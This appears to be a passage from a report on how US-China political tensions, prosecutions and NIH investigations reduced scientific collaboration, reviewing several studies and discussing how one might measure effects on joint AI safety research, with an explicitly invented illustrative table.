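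After 2018, the first group's papers with Americans fell by about 7% relative to the second group's papers with Europeans. Citations of all the first group's work fell by about 13%, though the number of papers hardly changed. These scientists replaced their lost American partners with people who were, on average, less accomplished. They also became less likely to publish with a new American co-author and more likely to keep an old one, which suggests the pressure prevented new partnerships more than it broke up established ones.

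The economists treat everything the Trump administration did to joint research in 2018 as a single shock, so they can't separate the effect of prosecutions from that of funding rules, let alone speeches. They also had to leave out scientists who worked heavily with both Americans and Europeans, and those scientists were more successful on average than the ones in the study.

### The NIH investigations

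In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for foreign money that scientists had not disclosed. By July 2021, the known investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of them concerned China. Some scientists lost grants or jobs.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had written with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had written only with people in other foreign countries. Relative to the second group, the first group's output of medical papers fell by 2.1% from 2019 to 2021, and citations of those papers fell by 10.1%.

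The effect must have reached far beyond the 214 people investigated. Even if all of them had belonged to the first group and stopped publishing, the group's output would have dropped by only about 0.6%, unless they were much more productive than their colleagues. Twelve scientists told the researchers about lost grants, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects there. This chilling effect came from fear of investigations rather than offense at rhetoric.

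The pandemic complicates the result because it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. Jia and colleagues respond that the gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money. It is harder to determine how far the result applies to AI, since most AI research doesn't need NIH grants or cell samples from laboratories that may be closed.

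### Evidence that hostility itself matters

Flynn and colleagues tried to measure the effect of US-Chinese tension in general from 2016, when Donald Trump made China a central theme of his presidential campaign. They studied science and engineering as a whole up to 2019.

In a sample of 129,223 online CVs of doctoral students, those with Chinese names became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. Many went to other English-speaking countries, and enrolment in China did not increase. Researchers in the United States with Chinese names published 8% to 11% less than similar colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China who had relied on American research had no clear loss of output.

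Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility kept people away, and that formal policy alone cannot explain their results. Most of the formal restrictions came in 2018, two years after these changes began, and the proportion of Chinese students refused visas did not jump in 2016. The decline also affected people with Chinese names who had no recorded ties to China. Doctoral applications from Chinese nationals dropped by about a third relative to those from other applicants at one university in a Republican-leaning state, but not at a university in a Democratic-leaning state. No admissions office or consulate had yet made a decision about these students.

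This study is the best evidence that rhetoric can reduce scientific exchange even when no rule restricts it, but it has weaknesses. Its comparison of applications covers only two universities because no others supplied usable data. In the study, "hostility" includes public opinion and expected future rules as well as political speech. A student who avoids Florida because she expects a visa ban is reacting to a rule, even if the government never adopts it.

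The dates are also a little too early. Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had mostly applied the previous winter, when Trump was still one of several Republican candidates, and papers that appeared in 2016 reported earlier work. Some of the change may therefore have had an earlier cause. Flynn and colleagues did not measure joint papers, though fewer Chinese students in American laboratories would probably mean fewer joint papers later.

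### What the dates rule out

If joint AI papers peaked in 2019, AI companies' statements about China in 2025 and 2026 cannot have started the decline, though they could have deepened or prolonged it. Anthropic did not exist until 2021. The dates don't rule out hostile language in general as a cause, because Trump had called China an enemy in a campaign book well before the peak.

Zhang and colleagues describe the two networks as separating from 2022, the year the China Initiative ended. Cooperation might have recovered after that if prosecutions had been the main obstacle, but other factors make this hard to judge. Washington introduced its broad chip controls in the same year, the NIH's investigations continued, and scientists may have stayed cautious because they expected the prosecutions to return. *Pandora's Box* quotes a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, as acknowledging that government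 actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

### A before-and-after comparison with invented numbers

A researcher could investigate whether a hostile episode in AI reduced joint US-Chinese work on safety by comparing joint safety papers with joint papers in another AI field, such as computer vision, and with safety papers that Americans wrote with Canadians. All the numbers in this table are invented.

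| Kind of paper | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese, safety | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| US-Chinese, computer vision | 2,000 | 1,800 | −10% |
| US-Canadian, safety | 160 | 152 | −5% |

If joint safety papers had followed the same trend as computer vision, there would have been 180 in the second year. The actual number was 30 lower, a shortfall of about 17%. The Canadian row makes it less likely that safety researchers everywhere had begun to publish less, for instance because more of them had joined secretive companies.

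A shortfall of thirty papers could still be due to chance. If papers appear independently and at random, the standard error of the difference, in logarithms, is √(1/200 + 1/150 + 1/2000 + 1/1800), or about 0.11. The 95% range for the true effect runs from a loss of 33% to a gain of 4%. With ten times as many papers of every kind, the same percentages would be very hard to explain by chance. Joint work on alignment is probably so rare that only a drastic fall would be clear within a year.

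Even a convincing shortfall would show only that something had reduced joint safety work more than joint vision work. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic banned Chinese customers in the same announcement in which it insulted their government, and a count of papers could not show how much of any shortfall was due to the ban and how much to the insult.

Computer vision is also an imperfect comparison. Several Chinese vision companies have been under American trade restrictions since 2019, which might be reducing the number of joint vision papers. That would make the decline in joint safety papers look smaller than it was. Hostile talk about AI could also discourage vision researchers, in which case the comparison would understate the effect she was trying to measure.

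Publication delay also makes it hard to link a decline in joint papers to a particular episode. Suppose an episode on 1 January 2026 immediately cuts the number of new joint projects by 40%. If half of all projects lead to a paper the following year and half the year after that, the number of joint papers doesn't change in 2026. It is 20% lower in 2027, and the full 40% drop appears only in 2028. By then there will have been other disputes, and perhaps a new president, that could also explain the decline.

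AI researchers publish faster than biologists, since a conference can accept a paper within five months of submission, but they still need time to find a partner and do the work. Jia and colleagues warn that their estimates may be too low because scientists' decisions not to start projects had not yet had time to reduce the number of published papers. The joint papers of 2026 are therefore unlikely to show much about the effect of what Anthropic said in September 2025.

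### Scientists who say they avoided contact

Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of those whose recent research had involved China, 16% had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was to distance themselves from their Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. If that 61% refers to those who ended or suspended a collaboration, about one in ten researchers with Chinese projects did so for this reason.

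In the same survey, half of the Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), which surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, found that the fear also discouraged experienced researchers from seeking federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science. An American safety researcher of Chinese origin who avoids federal grants may have less money for joint work, even with a partner who is not under suspicion.

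AI researchers said similar things in 2026. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that, from personal observation, there were "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries. That description is hard to reconcile with the thousands of joint papers in the databases, but it may be accurate for the people Ren knows. A professor at a leading public university said it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

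These accounts show that the fear is real, and most people who explain it mention investigations. The surveys predate the AI companies' statements about China. Another count of papers would be less useful here than a new survey asking AI safety researchers whether they had declined a Chinese partner and, if so, whether a law, legal advice or a speech had deterred them.

### Reading each other's work

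Counts of joint papers miss much of the exchange, because AI researchers in both countries also read each other's open work. The WIRED article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that Alibaba's Qwen model appeared in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. Researchers can use Qwen without a Chinese co-author, and Alibaba's engineers can read the results. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems were "inextricably enmeshed" and that both benefited.

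Hostile writing also reaches Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found 13 Chinese articles about "Situational Awareness", an essay urging the United States to preserve its dominance through a Manhattan Project for AI, and only six about "Superintelligence Strategy", which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. Part of the difference came from interest in the first essay's author, who had made money with a hedge fund, so Chinese readers may not prefer the more aggressive argument, but they were evidently willing to read it.

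However, politics can also affect what scientists read. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, scientists in China cited American research less relative to British research. The American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 3.2 points for recent work of the highest quality, which scientists would most want to keep up with. American scientists on the whole cited Chinese work as often as before, but US teams that included someone with a Chinese name cited it less, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to a connection with China.

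Those figures cover all of science and end in 2019, when far fewer people were working on AI safety. New AI papers are usually free online, but the biologists and physicists in the study could also read most of the American papers they stopped citing. They may have heard about fewer of these papers because they had fewer former classmates in American laboratories to recommend them.
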